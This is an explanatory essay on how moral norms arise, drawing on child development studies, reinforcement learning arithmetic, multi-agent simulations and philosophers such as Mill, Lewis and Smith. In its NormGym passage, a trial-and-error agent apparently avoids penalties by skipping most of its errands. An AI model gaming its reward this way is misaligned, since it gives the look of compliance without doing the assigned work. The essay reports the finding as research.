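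None of these experiments tests for an innate learning mechanism, because the babies had no norm to learn. Hamlin told UBC Psychology that the study "doesn't settle that debate" about whether morality is learned or innate, although she thinks it favours the view that part of our moral sense is built in.

### Growing into local norms

Older children can play games with real rewards, and researchers can compare how children play in different societies. If children everywhere begin alike and become more like the adults around them, they probably learn the local norms, even if something inborn helps them do so.

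*The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies* (Amir, Ahl and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and the Shuar communities of Amazonian Ecuador. The children played four games for sweets, and the researchers used the games to measure fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty. According to Boston College, the researchers also asked more than 160 other children and nearly 90 adults what they thought people should do. This is valuable because researchers in many earlier studies measured only behaviour and had to guess at the norms behind it.

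Younger children in all five societies mostly did what got them the most sweets. From about the age of eight, children's choices increasingly matched the values of their own community. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* reports that in some societies older children became more likely to turn down an unfair advantage or to share with strangers. Shuar children focused on making the most of the available sweets and wasting none. The adults around them considered this right, so the children were following their community's norm.

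These results count against a strong form of innate content, in which every normal child develops the same rule of equal sharing and acts on it. They do not show that five-year-olds lack moral standards. A child can know that she should share and still want all the sweets. The honesty game gave some evidence of this, because children often knew the right answer before they consistently acted on it. Selfish behaviour at five is also compatible with liking helpers in infancy, since even a selfish person would prefer to live among generous people.

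By contrast, children and adults in all five societies strongly agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes. We would expect this if the tendency to excuse accidents were inborn, but all five communities could also teach it, and a five-year-old has probably heard "she didn't mean to" hundreds of times. The games also concerned sweets, so the result may not extend to more serious harm. The study did not include the iTaukei of Fiji, who judge accidental harm more harshly than North Americans do. A society like theirs would be the best place to find out whether young children excuse accidents before they learn to be stricter.

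Twin studies could not settle the question either. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins have more similar moral attitudes, researchers infer that genes contribute to the differences between people. But if everyone agrees that accidents deserve forgiveness, there are no differences to explain. Similarly, genes are the reason people normally have five fingers on each hand, but many of the differences between adults come from accidents with machinery, so a twin study of finger number might find little genetic influence. Conversely, people who had all learned from others that wrongdoers deserve punishment might still differ in their views on punishment, partly because they inherited different temperaments.

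### When children start to conform

Children in very different societies seem to begin following local norms at a similar age. ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019) describes research led by Bailey House and Joan Silk in eight societies, ranging from cities in Germany and India to rural communities in Ecuador and Vanuatu. They found that children began to adopt the cooperative norms of the adults around them during a similar period.

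*Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) summarises an experiment by House and colleagues in which a video was enough to influence how children shared. Children aged 4 to 15 in six societies watched a local adult call the generous choice in a sharing game "right" and the selfish choice "wrong". Others heard that both choices were fine. The first group made the generous choice more often in all six societies. The effect appeared between the ages of six and eight and grew stronger through childhood.

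Because the researchers decided which video each child saw, we can be fairly confident that the adult's words caused the difference. The shared timetable is harder to interpret, since several changes at about age seven could produce it. An inborn mechanism for learning norms might mature then, just as adult teeth begin to come through. Children's memory and self-control are also improving, and adults in many places start giving them more responsibility.

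### Learning a neighbourhood's norms from photographs

Schroeder and colleagues tested whether children could work out norms without anyone stating them. They recruited 99 children aged 9 to 11 from the Boston area and gave them an online tour of "Neighborhood X", with photographs of 11 situations. Half the children saw considerate people, who put litter in the bin, waited their turn for the slide and handed back dropped money. The other half saw the same actors drop litter, cut in line and pocket the money.

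The children then estimated how many people in the neighbourhood would do various things, including three the tour had not shown, such as recycling and helping an elderly neighbour with groceries. Those who had seen the inconsiderate people also expected far fewer people to recycle or help with groceries, so they had formed a general impression of the place and were not simply remembering pictures.

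Each child also divided 13 quarters with an anonymous child from their own neighbourhood, and later with one from Neighborhood X. Children typically gave six quarters to a child from their own neighbourhood or from the considerate version of Neighborhood X, but five to a child from the inconsiderate version. Children who saw a bigger difference between the two neighbourhoods tended to change their giving more, though this accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation in how much they changed.

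When asked again, the children disapproved of littering and of keeping someone else's package as much as they had before. The tour also didn't affect how much they helped the experimenters with a tedious code-writing task afterwards. This result helps distinguish a norm from a moral standard, because the children adjusted what they did to fit the behaviour they expected in a new place, but a few photographs did not persuade them that littering was acceptable.

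Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have given less for other reasons, either to punish a child they expected to be selfish or because they saw people in the inconsiderate neighbourhood as outsiders. The participants were also mostly well-off, white and already generous, so the experiment could hardly show whether children become kinder after moving somewhere kinder.

Schroeder and colleagues consider the results consistent with an evolved psychology for learning norms, but the results are equally consistent with domain-general learning. A ten-year-old has had years of practice at drawing conclusions about people, and could learn norms through the same general reasoning that lets a child infer from wet umbrellas in the hall that it is raining.

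### Sharing in the Congo Basin

Distant societies are hard to compare because places like Boston and the Amazon differ in climate, wealth, schooling and much else besides norms. Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, reduced this problem by studying two peoples who live in the same villages in the Republic of the Congo. The BaYaka are foragers who believe that anyone who has food must share it, and that others have a right to ask for some. The Bandongo, who fish and farm, treat food as the family's property, have specific duties to elders and in-laws, and keep track of debts. The two peoples also trade with each other and have additional norms about what each owes the other.

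The researchers predicted that children would learn to share with their own group first, since most trading with the other group begins in adolescence. They had 179 children and adults choose between keeping two sweets and giving one away, once with a recipient from their own group and once with a recipient from the other.

The prediction failed. Children's sharing became adult-like at an estimated age of about 12 or 13 for nearly every combination of group and recipient, but the estimates were very uncertain. For Bandongo sharing with their own people, the range was 6 to 20. Lew-Levy and colleagues conclude that children acquire both sets of norms by middle childhood, but the game is weak evidence for this. In their model, the starting rate of sharing, before any learning, was 42 per cent, and the adult rates were between 36 and 45 per cent. If adults share about as often as small children,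 the game can't show when children learned to behave like adults. Lew-Levy and colleagues also warn that giving a sweet to an anonymous stranger is unlike real sharing in these villages, where people know one another.

Their interviews are more informative. They asked 66 adults how they had learned to share with their own people. Among the Bandongo, 22 of 35 described instruction, and 8 described watching or imitating others. Among the BaYaka, only 4 of 31 described instruction, while 24 described watching or imitating. One Bandongo woman remembered that after she cooked a meal and ate all of it herself, her father said she should give some away, even if only a little. A BaYaka man said he had watched how older children shared and had then shared with his friends.

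Lew-Levy and colleagues suggest that Bandongo norms need more explaining because they depend on who the other person is. BaYaka children also have more chances to watch other people, since they live closer to their neighbours and have less privacy. Either way, children in the same village can learn to share in quite different ways, so a theory of how people acquire norms has to allow for more than explicit teaching and scolding.

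Adults' memories of childhood are unreliable, though. None of the BaYaka mentioned being given the job of sharing food, yet the researchers had seen adults send children to other households with plates of food every evening. Among the neighbouring Aka, caregivers may insult, hit or withhold food from a child who refuses to share, and people may easily forget such lessons too. Several BaYaka adults told the interviewers that they had taught themselves to share. Asked to explain, one man said, "I learned to share myself, by looking at other people".

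## How approval and punishment could teach a shared standard

The Bandongo and BaYaka adults said they had learned to share by being taught or by watching others. Anyone who thinks morality is learned has to explain how such experiences could make a child follow a norm for its own sake, and how everyone around her could end up with the same norm.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguished external sanctions, such as other people's displeasure, from an internal one, the pain that a well-brought-up person feels on failing in a duty. Mill believed that people acquire their moral feelings, and that early training can attach them to almost anything, however absurd. He compared virtue to money, which people first want for what it buys and later want for its own sake. But he also thought that people would abandon a purely artificial morality once they examined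 it. He believed that ours lasts because it rests on a natural desire for unity with other people.

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner studied how consequences change the behaviour of rats and pigeons. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he argued that groups control their members in a similar way, by calling behaviour good or bad and rewarding or punishing it accordingly. Food, help and company usually come from people who approve of us, so approval itself becomes rewarding. Skinner also thought punishment suppresses behaviour only for a while.

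### What a sweet is worth

Researchers often describe this kind of learning with a simple rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the learner's current estimate of how good an action is. The reward, r, is how good the latest outcome was, and is negative if the outcome was bad. The prediction error, r − V, is how much better or worse things went than the learner expected. The learning rate, α (alpha), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far V moves towards r. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V.

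Suppose a boy keeps finding sweets that he isn't supposed to take. Eating one is worth +1. Half the time an adult notices and disapproves, which subtracts 3 and makes the outcome −2. The average of +1 and −2 is −0.5.

If V starts at 0 and α is 0.2, V rises to 0.2 when the boy gets away with his first sweet. If an adult catches him the second time, V falls to 0.2 + 0.2 × (−2 − 0.2) = −0.24. Luck varies from child to child, but if many children kept taking sweets, their average V would be about −0.34 after five tries and −0.45 after ten, and would approach −0.5.

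If nobody ever watched again, every sweet would be worth +1, and V would rise from −0.45 to −0.16 after one more sweet and to +0.07 after two. Two unpunished sweets would undo the lesson of the previous ten, which fits Skinner's low opinion of punishment.

But the boy has to take a sweet to find this out. If he stops taking sweets once V falls below 0, he will never discover that the adults have gone. Most children who followed this policy would stop after their first scolding. To keep V above 0, a child would have to get away with at least four sweets before the first scolding, and only one child in 16 would be that lucky.

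Avoidance can also be a mistake from the beginning. If adults noticed only one theft in five, taking a sweet would be worth +0.4 on average, but a boy caught on his first try would still stop stealing. Real children are curious and dare one another to do things, so they probably discover such mistakes more often than this boy would.

The boy has only one value for taking sweets, whoever is in the room. *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) uses a more sophisticated method, Q-learning, in which each simulated player keeps a separate value for each action in each situation. A boy who kept separate values could learn that taking sweets is bad when his grandmother is in the room and good when she isn't. The learning rule therefore explains obedience under supervision better than it explains internalisation.

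There is some evidence that human brains treat agreement with other people as a reward. Heyes describes experiments in which adults judged faces or pieces of music and then heard whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, while disagreement activated areas that process punishment. In another study, people learned which option a group preferred through the same dopamine-dependent mechanisms they used to learn which of two boxes earned points. The judgments in these studies were mostly matters of taste, and people might learn moral norms differently. Heyes adds that psychopaths, who have impaired moral judgment, also have difficulty with learning unrelated to morality, but one impairment need not cause the other.

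### From one child to a group

The adults in this example already agree about sweets. To see how agreement could arise, suppose there are no adults. One other child sees each theft, and a fraction *s* of the children object when they see one. If an objection still counts as −3, taking a sweet is worth 1 − 3*s* on average. This average is negative when more than a third of the children object, so children learn to leave sweets alone in that case and to take them when fewer than a third object.

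Suppose also that children who have given up taking sweets start objecting when others take them, and that children who take sweets stop objecting. A playground where 40 per cent object at the start will drift towards everyone objecting, while one where 25 per cent object will drift towards nobody objecting. The children in the two playgrounds could otherwise be exactly alike, and each group might think its own rule was obvious.

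This would explain why people within a group agree and why groups differ. It does not explain why Curry and colleagues found people approving of much the same seven behaviours in so many societies, unless most groups start on the same side of the tipping point. They might do so for rules that protect people from harm. A girl will object without any training when someone takes her sweets, so most groups should end up with a rule against stealing from one another, but they could end up with different rules about hats.

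This explanation assumes that children who leave the sweets alone will object when others take them, which is doubtful. Objecting takes effort and may start a fight, so each child would do better to leave it to somebody else. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a second-order dilemma, because the group solves its original problem only if somebody takes on the enforcement. According to *Normative Modules* (2024), the willingness to punish on other people's behalf is a fundamental puzzle in research on human origins, since punishers put themselves at a disadvantage and get no direct benefit.

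The political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that groups could also punish people who fail to punish, under second-order rules he called metanorms (Warnakulasuriya et al., 2025, *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*). Metanorms give bystanders a reason to object, but somebody then has to punish the bystanders who don't. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats sanctioning as a convention that grows stronger with use. Each sanction discourages the forbidden act and adds to the precedent for punishing it. This could explain why people continue to punish an act, but the first person to punish it has no precedent to follow.

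### Simulated berry-pickers

Computer simulations can show whether learners of this kind would settle on a norm. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained groups of 12 neural networks to gather berries in a simulated world, with eight playing at a time. Each berry was worth 4 points. Berries of one colour out of 24 were poisonous, and 100 time steps after a network ate one, every later berry was worth only 1 point to it. The networks could also zap one another with a beam. The user lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

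In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and whichever agent zapped it received 35 points, a net gain of 15 because firing the beam used 20.

Without the taboo, the groups never learned to avoid the poison, because it took effect too long after the meal. With the taboo, they first became better at punishing offenders and then ate fewer of the forbidden berries. An agent could avoid the poison without finding out that it was poisonous. Köster and colleagues compare this with the custom among some Latin American groups of adding ash to maize as it cooks. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a serious disease, but people who follow the custom generally can't explain it.

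In a third set of groups, the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo. These agents broke taboos more often at first, since they had twice as many forbidden berries to eat. Later they broke them less often than agents that had only the useful taboo, and they avoided the poison better. Köster and colleagues think the pointless rule helped because it gave agents more practice at punishing and at recognising offences. The rule also seemed to prevent relapses into zapping innocent agents. But these groups earned more only in the middle of training, perhaps because enforcing a useless rule also reduced their earnings.

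Köster and colleagues wrote the taboos themselves and rewarded the agents for enforcing them, so the agents learned to enforce and obey a norm but did not have to invent one.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed the ready-made taboos. In one of their two games, agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it occupied, so everyone did better if the group chose one colour. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, half got twice as much from green, and none preferred blue.

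Every agent could see a record of who had zapped whom, and used it to predict which behaviour the group would punish. An agent received a bonus for zapping when it predicted the group would disapprove of the behaviour, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it predicted approval.

In these groups, slight patterns of punishment that arose by chance became norms. On average, more than half the berries became a single colour, and the agents earned more than ordinary learners even after the researchers subtracted losses from punishment. The agents did better because they had changed when they used the beam, not because they zapped one another less.

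Some groups of agents settled on planting blue, which nobody preferred. Agents that happened to plant blue early and punish free-riders could reinforce that pattern until it was hard to abandon. If human norms sometimes arise this way, everyone in a society may agree on and enforce a standard even though they would all be better off with a different one.

In the second game, where agents had to agree on which kind of pollution to clean up, Vinitsky and colleagues tested agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw for themselves. These agents did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with the full public record. When agents kept revising their predictions throughout training, their earnings rose early and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why, but they suggest that the agents may have forgotten the norm because once nobody broke it, nobody was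 punished. A boy who has stopped taking sweets may keep avoiding them because he gets no new evidence, but the same lack of evidence may cause a group to lose its rule once everyone obeys it.

### Newcomers who have to learn the rule

These simulations show that sanctions can produce a shared norm, but the agents needed an enormous amount of practice. A person starting a new job usually learns the unwritten rules much faster. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current AI systems can do this.

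In the experiment, a newcomer entered a simulated place such as a café or clothes shop, where the other agents already had a norm. The 50 norms were deliberately arbitrary, such as using only a certain door or queuing in a zigzag. Anyone who broke the norm got a red X for one time step. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer had to complete new errands without breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Errands completed without breaking the norm |
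|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm in advance | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |
| Better of two programs trained by trial and error | 12.7% |

The figure for people is based on the best result for each norm, not an average. Li and colleagues tested 50 participants on 25 of the norms, mainly to check that the tasks were possible.

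The programs that learn by trial and error are the most like the boy with the sweets. Li and colleagues trained a separate program on each norm for a million steps, penalizing it for breaking the norm and for collisions. One of the two versions completed every errand when there were no penalties, but only about a tenth of them when there were. It may have learned to avoid penalties by avoiding most of its errands, much as a child who is scolded too often might stop taking part.

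The language models had difficulty learning from what happened to others. Their descriptions of the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw agents behaving acceptably. GPT-5.6 Sol once inferred that agents must not come within six squares of a member of another group. It kept this rule while other agents made 173 such moves without punishment, and revised it only when it was punished itself. A child who ignored unpunished behaviour in the same way could not learn the narrow rule about toys on the stairs.

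Human participants said they had learned mainly by watching others, or by both watching others and making their own mistakes. So people probably don't learn norms just from their own rewards and punishments. This is evidence against the simplest reinforcement account, but not against domain-general learning, since people also learn to cook or play chess by watching others.

Discussion may teach more than sanctions do. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 language-model agents play 20 rounds of an investment game like the one Fehr and Gächter used. The agents played in groups of four, and each had 10 units to keep or invest. They rated one another after each round, and those with poor ratings had fewer chances to choose their partners. Agents that contributed less than their partners received worse ratings, but this led them to contribute only slightly more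 in the next round. The increase was much larger when agents talked before each round.

The researchers also asked each agent privately what others usually contributed and what contribution was socially acceptable. The agent's answers became part of the information it used in later rounds. Asking these questions raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units in all four model families they tested. The agents' answers became more alike over time, though the agents agreed more about what others did than about what was acceptable.

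These agents had learned from a great deal of human writing about cooperation before the game began, so they were hardly learning norms from nothing. But the experiment illustrates a problem with studying norms through behaviour alone. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that a group may contribute generously because its members share expectations, copy one another, or want better treatment.

Harsher punishment does not always help a group. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), stronger punishment generally helped simulated groups survive longer when their resource grew at a moderate rate, but the benefit did not increase steadily with the strength of the punishment.

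### What the learner has to start with

A learner with no likes or dislikes would learn nothing from approval or punishment. If the boy found sweets no better than gravel and scoldings no worse than silence, r would be 0 on every try and V would stay at 0. Programmers gave the simulated agents their rewards. Children cannot have learned all of theirs by reinforcement, because reinforcement requires something the learner already finds rewarding.

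The reinforcement account therefore needs at least one innate reward, but no innate moral content. That reward might not even be social. A baby might be indifferent to frowns at first and come to dislike them because they often precede a smack or the loss of a toy. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and Skinner explained the value of approval in much the same way. On that view, pain, hunger and a general ability to learn might be enough for this learning to begin.

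Evolution could also have given people a tendency to follow their group's norms. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, simulated groups of 16 agents that could cooperate and punish those that didn't. Each agent inherited a number between 0 and 1 that set how much weight it gave to the group's norm relative to its own payoff. These numbers began close to 0. Groups that cooperated more were more likely to be copied into the next generation, but within each group, agents with higher payoffs had more offspring.

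After 30,000 generations, the number rose to between 0.2 and 0.4 under norms that encouraged punishing more than cooperating, and more than 80 per cent of agents cooperated. When the norm placed the highest possible value on cooperating and only a medium value on punishing, about 3 per cent cooperated. Apparently a norm that demands too much can prevent agents from evolving to care about it.

Kido and Takezawa set the content of this norm themselves, and it always favoured helping the group. Their agents evolved a readiness to follow the norm rather than knowledge of its content. The simulation suggests how such a readiness could have evolved, but does not show whether people have it.

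### Hugs, habits and rules

Heyes thinks people inherit quite a lot, but nothing specifically for norms. In her account, natural selection improved our general ability to learn and remember, inclined us to pay attention to faces and voices, and made us more sensitive to social rewards than our ancestors were. These changes help children learn from other people about everything, including food and tools.

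Heyes divides normative behaviour into compliance, enforcement and commentary. Compliance means doing what other group members approve of and avoiding what they forbid. Enforcement means responding favourably to approved behaviour and unfavourably to forbidden behaviour. Commentary means saying what people ought to do.

Young children learn compliance through rewards. A toddler learns that giving someone a toy often leads to a hug, just as she learns that reaching for a toy gets her the toy. She can also learn this by watching another child give a toy and get a hug. Heyes gives the example of a Victorian child who had to stand whenever an adult came into the room. At first the child stood because adults smiled. After many repetitions, standing became a habit and felt pleasant in itself.

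A child would then internalise a norm without needing a special mechanism for norms. By the learning rule, though, the pleasure of following the norm should fade if other people's smiles stop for good. Heyes's explanation therefore works well for a child who follows a norm while alone for an afternoon, but less well for someone who keeps an unpopular promise for 20 years.

Heyes thinks enforcement can begin with a dislike of the unfamiliar. People and other animals tend to like what they have met before, and unexpected events are often unpleasant. A child who sees someone behaving oddly may feel uncomfortable and become unfriendly. That unfriendliness punishes the odd behaviour even if the child doesn't know of any rule and isn't trying to change anyone's behaviour.

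Familiarity explains why people are hostile to harmless oddities, but it should also make them tolerate common wrongs. The children who saw photographs of a neighbourhood where people behaved inconsiderately still disapproved of littering, although a few photographs may not have made littering very familiar to them.

Three-year-olds sometimes say "No, it does not go like this!" when a puppet handles an object differently from an adult. Many psychologists take this as a sign that the children think the puppet has broken a norm. Heyes suggests that they find the unfamiliar action unpleasant and have learned that words like "no" and "must" make people stop. To decide between these explanations, she proposes first rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult did, then having a puppet copy the adult. If the protests come from general learning, the children should now object to the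 copying.

According to Heyes, animals could have norms in this basic sense, because compliance and enforcement do not require language. For example, vervet monkeys would have such norms if newcomers adopted a group's food preferences because group members rewarded or punished them for what they ate.

Commentary requires language. As children grow, they begin to think about what others expect as well as what others do. Heyes calls this culturally acquired way of thinking a cognitive gadget, and argues that children learn it from conversation. This way of thinking also changes how they interpret their feelings. A girl who feels vaguely uneasy after refusing to help can learn to recognise the feeling as guilt, and to see her annoyance with others who refuse as justified.

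Heyes cites evidence that talk and culture affect moral development. In Western samples, children who use words such as "must" and "should" more often tend to have parents who do the same. Chinese children begin at about three to favour people who have helped others, and German children at about five. People with more years of schooling do better on tests of moral reasoning.

None of this shows that conversation builds the whole skill. Parents who often say "should" also pass on their genes, and the tests of moral reasoning may partly measure how well people talk. Heyes's better evidence is that six-year-olds usually can't find the moral of a story, but can after explaining the story to an adult. This shows that conversation can improve moral thinking, though it could do so by exercising a partly inborn ability.

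### Caring what admired people think

Byrnes gives innate social reward a larger role than Heyes does. He proposes an "Approval Reward" that makes other people's approval pleasant and their disapproval unpleasant, even when we only imagine them. He thinks this effect is strongest when the approval or disapproval comes from people we like or admire.

If Byrnes is right, a boy who is alone with the sweets may still feel bad about taking one, because he imagines his grandmother's face. Suppose the thought takes 1.5 off the value of the sweet. Each secret sweet is then worth −0.5, and V will never become positive, however often he gets away with it. If the thought takes off only 0.5, each secret sweet is worth +0.5, and V will turn positive on the third try instead of the second.

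Approval Reward can therefore explain lasting internalisation, but only if the imagined disapproval is strong enough to outweigh the temptation. Byrnes describes imagined approval as a faint echo of real approval. He thinks its effects add up because people enjoy it so often, perhaps by thinking about how they look to others 10,000 times a day, though that number is a guess.

Byrnes's account helps explain why people follow some norms and not others. A 13-year-old may copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds because only the older teenagers' approval feels important. Someone who rebels against her parents may be following the norms of friends, film characters or historical figures she admires.

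Byrnes thinks Approval Reward also affects which desires people regard as their own. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers, he may see walking as what he really wants and the desire to read as a weakness. If they admire readers, he might see the two desires the other way round. This is close to what Mill described, because outside pressure has become part of how the man judges himself.

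Approval Reward requires the brain to detect when someone approves. Genes cannot list every compliment in English, and Byrnes thinks people learn nearly all their concepts during their lives. Some inborn mechanism must therefore respond to patterns of brain activity whose meaning the genes don't specify. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which Byrnes revised in May 2026, proposes that simple inborn visual detectors, learning in the amygdala and involuntary shifts of attention make this possible. Byrnes builds this explanation from neuroscience findings but presents it as a sketch.

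### How punishment could get started

One objection to Byrnes is that Approval Reward cannot start norm enforcement where none exists. If people in a group already punish liars, Carol can earn approval by punishing one, because others will see that she values honesty. But if nobody has ever punished anyone for breaking a norm, others will have no reason to interpret her behaviour that way, so neither Carol nor anyone else will expect approval for punishing a liar.

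Byrnes answers that punishment could begin for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth makes Alice's evening worse by arguing for sushi. Alice begins to see her as an enemy, gets angry and tries to make her suffer for it. Alice isn't enforcing a norm, and she may not think Beth has done anything wrong.

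People who see many such quarrels learn that anger is a sign of what someone dislikes. Suppose Carol admires Doris, and Doris dislikes something that Ella does. If Carol gets angry with Ella, Doris will probably conclude that Carol shares her opinion. Carol expects this, so she finds the idea of getting angry rewarding. Ella's offence could be dishonesty or wearing the wrong jeans, so this would also explain why people punish harmless behaviour.

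Byrnes and Heyes both trace enforcement back to a hostility that is not yet moral. Byrnes thinks this hostility begins when someone makes another person's life worse, but Heyes thinks it can begin when someone does something unfamiliar. Researchers might be able to test this by showing young children common but harmful acts alongside rare but harmless ones. If Heyes is right, the children should sometimes be unfriendly to people who do the rare, harmless things, even before seeing anyone else object.

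Other evidence suggests that people can learn to comply with a standard without learning to enforce it. Heyes describes research on people who had experienced institutions that effectively punished those who gave too little. These people gave more in economic games, but were no more likely to punish other players for being stingy. This is a problem for the playground example, where children who stop taking sweets start objecting to others who take them. It may also be a problem for Byrnes, unless the players saw no chance of winning approval by punishing.

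Much of Byrnes's explanation is still conjecture. He has not worked out how the brain comes to classify someone as an enemy, and he says scientists have not yet found the groups of neurons he thinks represent friends and enemies. He expects them to be in the hypothalamus, partly by analogy with the neurons that control hunger. His explanation of how punishment spreads depends less on these details, because anyone who wanted Doris's approval and had noticed what anger usually means could have the same reason to be angry with Ella.

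## Whether a sense of duty can be an instinct or a trained response

Heyes and Byrnes both attribute conscience to feelings that other people's reactions have trained. Some listeners wrote to Lewis with a simpler explanation, that the moral law was only a herd instinct and had developed like our other instincts.

Lewis granted that people may have a herd instinct and that it sometimes makes us want to help someone. But he thought that wanting to help was quite different from feeling that you ought to. Suppose you hear a cry from a man in danger. You will probably feel a desire to help him and a desire to keep out of danger yourself. You will also find something in you that tells you to follow the desire to help and suppress the desire to run away. Lewis gave three arguments that this something is not an instinct:

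- Whatever decides between two instincts cannot be either of them. A sheet of music tells a pianist which note to play, and it is not one of the notes on the keyboard.
- If a creature had nothing in its mind except two conflicting instincts, the stronger would win. Yet the moral law often tells us to side with the weaker one. We even stir up our own pity to get ourselves to do the right thing, and an instinct that is asleep can't wake itself up.
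- If the moral law were an instinct, we could point to some impulse that was always good, and there isn't one. A mother's love for her own children can make her unfair to other people's, while a soldier may have a duty to encourage his fighting instinct. Every note on a piano is right at one time and wrong at another.

Lewis's arguments work well against the people who wrote to him. Someone who always obeyed the wish to help would make a terrible judge, and Lewis warned that love of humanity without justice leads people to fake evidence in trials. But training could produce a sense of duty that is not the herd instinct or any other single impulse, so his arguments also need testing against that possibility.

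### The man on the bank

A hungry blackbird that sees worms on the lawn and a cat under the hedge also has to choose between two impulses, and nobody thinks it consults a moral law. Lewis would say the bird follows the stronger impulse. People may do something similar, but with more than two influences on what they do.

The psychologist Cushman (2013) distinguishes two ways people evaluate an action. Habitual evaluation relies on values learned from past rewards and punishments, such as the value a boy places on taking sweets. In planned evaluation, a person predicts the action's outcome and judges that.

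An experiment with rats shows the difference. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. They then take it out, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it back. Under some conditions the rat presses the lever again even though it no longer wants the food, which it would not do if it were planning.

People also react to actions apart from their outcomes. Cushman and colleagues had volunteers fire a replica gun at an experimenter's face or hammer a plastic pipe inside a trouser leg. The volunteers' blood vessels narrowed more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar movements that did not look harmful. They knew nobody would get hurt, so the reaction probably came from the action itself.

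Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a set of fixed reflexes, such as freezing when something bad seems likely. Experience can change what a person expects to be bad, but not the tendency to hold back from it. Crockett compares planning, habit and reflex to experts who each vote on what to do. In models of this kind, researchers add up the values and turn the total into a probability. If staying on the bank counts as 0 and jumping in has a total value of V, the simplest version of the formula for the chance of jumping in is

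1 / (1 + e^(−V))

where e is about 2.718. A total of 0 gives an even chance.

The numbers in this table are invented, and the planning column assumes that the man on the bank cares whether the other man lives.

| Man on the bank | Planning | Habit | Reflex | Total | Chance of jumping in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good swimmer, raised to help | +3 | +2 | −4 | +1 | 73% |
| Good swimmer, never taught to help | +3 | 0 | −4 | −1 | 27% |
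| Poor swimmer, raised to help | −2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | 2% |

In the top row, fear is the strongest single influence, but the man still jumps in about three times out of four because of a learned value. Lewis was right that something besides the two instincts must be at work, but it could be the result of years of praise for helping.

The calculation also reaches a decision by adding up, without a judge, much as a committee can decide by counting votes without a chair. Even if the sense of duty is not itself an instinct, just as the music is not one of the notes on the piano, the man could have learned it from his parents.

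Trained values depend on the situation, so they can also explain why no impulse is right every time. As Cushman points out, swinging a hammer at a nail and swinging it at a shin have different histories of reward and punishment. A boy can likewise learn to fight hard in the boxing ring but not to fight in the playground.

Lewis's claim that every impulse sometimes needs correcting is also ambiguous. If "the moral law" means whatever is in fact right, it can never be wrong, and no feeling could be the same thing. But if it means people's sense of duty, that is sometimes wrong too. Some of the men who sentenced witches to death probably felt they were doing their duty.

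His remark about waking up an instinct is harder to answer, because adding up fixed values does not explain why anyone would try to change them. Planning could explain it, as when a woman who knows she will not feel like running tomorrow leaves her shoes by the bed tonight. Crockett suggests that people can also train their habits by imagining how things would turn out, so a man who pictures the swimmer's children may be making himself more ready to jump.

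Choosing what to think about can itself be a trained response. Cushman gives the example of someone who keeps the rule "suppress emotions" in mind during a poker game and drops it afterward. There is evidence that the brain uses habitual learning to decide when to bring such a rule to mind. A girl whose parents praise her whenever she stops to think how her brother feels might learn to call up pity in the same way.

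### What the votes leave out

The man in the top row will stay on the bank about one time in four, probably thinking that he ought to jump. The total explains what he does but not this thought, which may be just as strong when he doesn't act on it. Lewis's distinction between wanting to help and thinking that you ought to help therefore still holds, even though none of his arguments rules out training.

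A learned dislike of an action is not enough to explain the thought that it is morally wrong. Ayars (2016) objects to Cushman's theory on the grounds that people learn to dislike many actions without judging them morally wrong. A boy who has fallen into nettles will hate the idea of going near them again, but he won't think it would be morally wrong. Ayars also points to a lack of evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgments, other things being equal.

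Cushman thinks habitual learning explains only part of morality. He thinks the aversion to incest between siblings has an innate basis, since it seems to depend partly on an evolved mechanism that leads people to treat those they grew up with as relatives. Something close to an instinct may therefore lie behind the moral rule against incest. But an instinctive aversion, like a learned one, does not fully explain a sense of duty, because a person can find something repulsive without thinking that nobody should do it.

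### Praise and deserving it

One way to fill the gap is to say that an action feels like a duty when we expect others to approve if we do it and disapprove if we don't. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith agreed that people are born wanting approval, an idea close to Byrnes's Approval Reward.

But Smith thought that a creature that wanted only approval would learn to fake its virtues and hide its vices. He concluded that people also want to be praiseworthy, which means deserving approval whether or not they get it.

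He had several kinds of evidence. Praise for something we did not do gives a sensible person little pleasure, because whoever praises us for it "applauds not us, but another person". Having behaved well can comfort us even if nobody ever finds out. People sometimes confess to dreadful crimes that no one could have discovered, although they know they will die for it.

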